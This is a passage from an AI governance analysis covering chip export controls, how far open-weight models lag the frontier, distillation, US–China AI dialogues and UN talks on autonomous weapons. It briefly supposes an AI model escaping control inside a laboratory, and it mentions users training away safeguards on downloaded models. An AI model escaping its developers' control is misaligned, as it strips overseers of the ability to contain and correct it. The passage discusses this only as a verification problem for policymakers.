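Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that public ones overstate their abilities, probably because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. All these comparisons also exclude the stronger models that leading companies have not released. Open-weight models are therefore probably more than three or four months behind the frontier, but unlikely to be several years behind.

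A short lag does not prove that the chip controls failed. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up completely or taken the lead. The lag also measures only the best model a country can make, not how many copies it can run. If China had a fifth of America's computing power, it might match an American model within four months but run only a fifth as many AI agents. In a war, or in research done by AI, that difference could matter more than the lag. Chip controls probably limit the number of agents a country can run more than the quality of its best model, and benchmark scores hardly reflect that number.

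A few months would be worth more if AI research speeded up as much as the supporters of deterrence by sabotage expect.

### When everyone can download the model

The same figures are much less encouraging for anyone trying to keep a capability from everyone. Models that anyone can download reach a given level of general capability about four months after proprietary models do, and a given level of cyber skill six or seven months after. A company can block a suspicious customer from a model it hosts, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which a downloadable model already showed serious cyberattack capability at low cost.

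American law does little to restrict open-weight models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open-weight models. The November 2026 rule removed the control category for model weights. Mozilla reports that the US government considered and rejected a ban on open models in the summer of 2026. A ban would have applied to American developers, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so it could have done little without China's help.

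A developer could remove cyberattack material from a model's training before releasing it, but users who want hacking skills could then choose another model. One developer therefore cannot keep the capability from spreading while others offer it for free. Barry ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cyber work.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Chip limits lose their effect on any particular capability because achieving it takes fewer chips as chips improve and developers find ways to get the same result from less computing. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 was only three points behind the leading closed model on one capability index, at 60 per cent of the price.

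Suppose a dangerous task takes $1 million worth of computing today, the cost falls tenfold every year, and controls limit a group to $10,000 worth. After two years the task will cost $10,000, which is within the group's limit. Tightening the limit tenfold, to $1,000, would gain the government only one more year. To keep the task out of reach permanently, the government would have to tighten the limit tenfold every year, until it was restricting ordinary computers. A slower fall in cost would only delay the problem. If the cost fell threefold a year, the original limit would last a little over four years.

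This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for a limit on chips, because some of the fall in cost may come from cheaper chips, which a limit on processing power would still cover. A limit also stays effective longer against training a model than against running one, but a group that can download a model does not need to train it.

By contrast, the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has barely changed in decades, so the limit of about 200 kg in the 2015 agreement with Iran would have constrained Iran about as much in its last year as in its first.

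A fixed limit on a country's chips can still preserve the leaders' advantage without preventing capabilities from spreading. The leaders use more computing power every year, so the limited country falls further behind in total computing power, even as it becomes able to do everything the leaders could do two years earlier. The November rule fixes its threshold at 12,000,000 units. Unless BIS revises it, the threshold will restrict China's share of frontier computing more each year while doing less to deny China any particular capability.

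### Copying a stronger model

A follower can also copy a leader through distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, without obtaining the leader's chips or stealing its files. The technique is common, but American companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of using it on their models without permission. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of China's progress distillation explains, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data.

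If distillation is the main reason that Chinese models are close behind, American companies could widen the gap by detecting copiers and shutting them out, and chip controls would be less important. If the Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research, American companies would lose customers by blocking them and gain little time. The next year may not show how much distillation matters. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, so the new chip rule will start to have an effect in February 2027. If American companies crack down on distillation at the same time and the Chinese lag grows, either change could be the cause.

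### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI risk took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next U.S. administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

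In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China tried again to cooperate on AI. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

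The dialogue obliges the two sides to meet, and it is easy to see whether they do. The incident channel is vaguer. The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

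Each government could check only part of this promise. If a Chinese model broke into American computers, Washington might trace the attack and would know whether Beijing had warned it. If a model escaped control inside a Chinese laboratory and did no damage abroad, Washington might never find out. Beijing would also have a reason to stay silent, because a warning would reveal how capable the model was. The channel is more useful for preventing misunderstandings, because a government under attack by another country's AI could ask whether the attack was an accident before it retaliated. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis, and the fate of the Geneva talks suggests that this habit is easily lost.

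Deeper cooperation faces resistance on the American side. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

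After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. He presented this as separate from competition, and in the same interview called for American laboratories to keep their lead. The understanding is a political promise, and no published text defines a "major" operation or specifies how much a human must do, so a commander who approves a list of targets in two seconds might satisfy it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

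Verification would be very hard, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered its launch. Inspectors would have to examine the command systems, which are among the last things a state would show a rival. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. The two leaders may keep the promise anyway, since neither wants to lose control of his forces. The promise would then be a useful statement of shared interest, but weak evidence that either country gave something up.

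None of these agreements limits what a company may train, sell or publish. Before the September summit, Brookings listed open models and chip controls among the questions the two countries still had to address. They have not begun to act together against the spread of AI to others, as the superpowers did with nuclear suppliers, although a terrorist with a capable model could harm both. The closest they have come is a plan to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If they ever wanted to limit which models are released, shared tests could help them agree on which are too dangerous.

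### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

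For now, the decision commits governments to negotiate and leaves them free to build and use any autonomous weapon they like. A future ban on possession would be hard to check, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Rules on use, which Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies of this kind, would be more practical. Such rules might require a person to approve each attack on people and the army to record who approved it. Investigators could then compare the records with what happened. This would work only if the army that carried out the attack handed over honest records.
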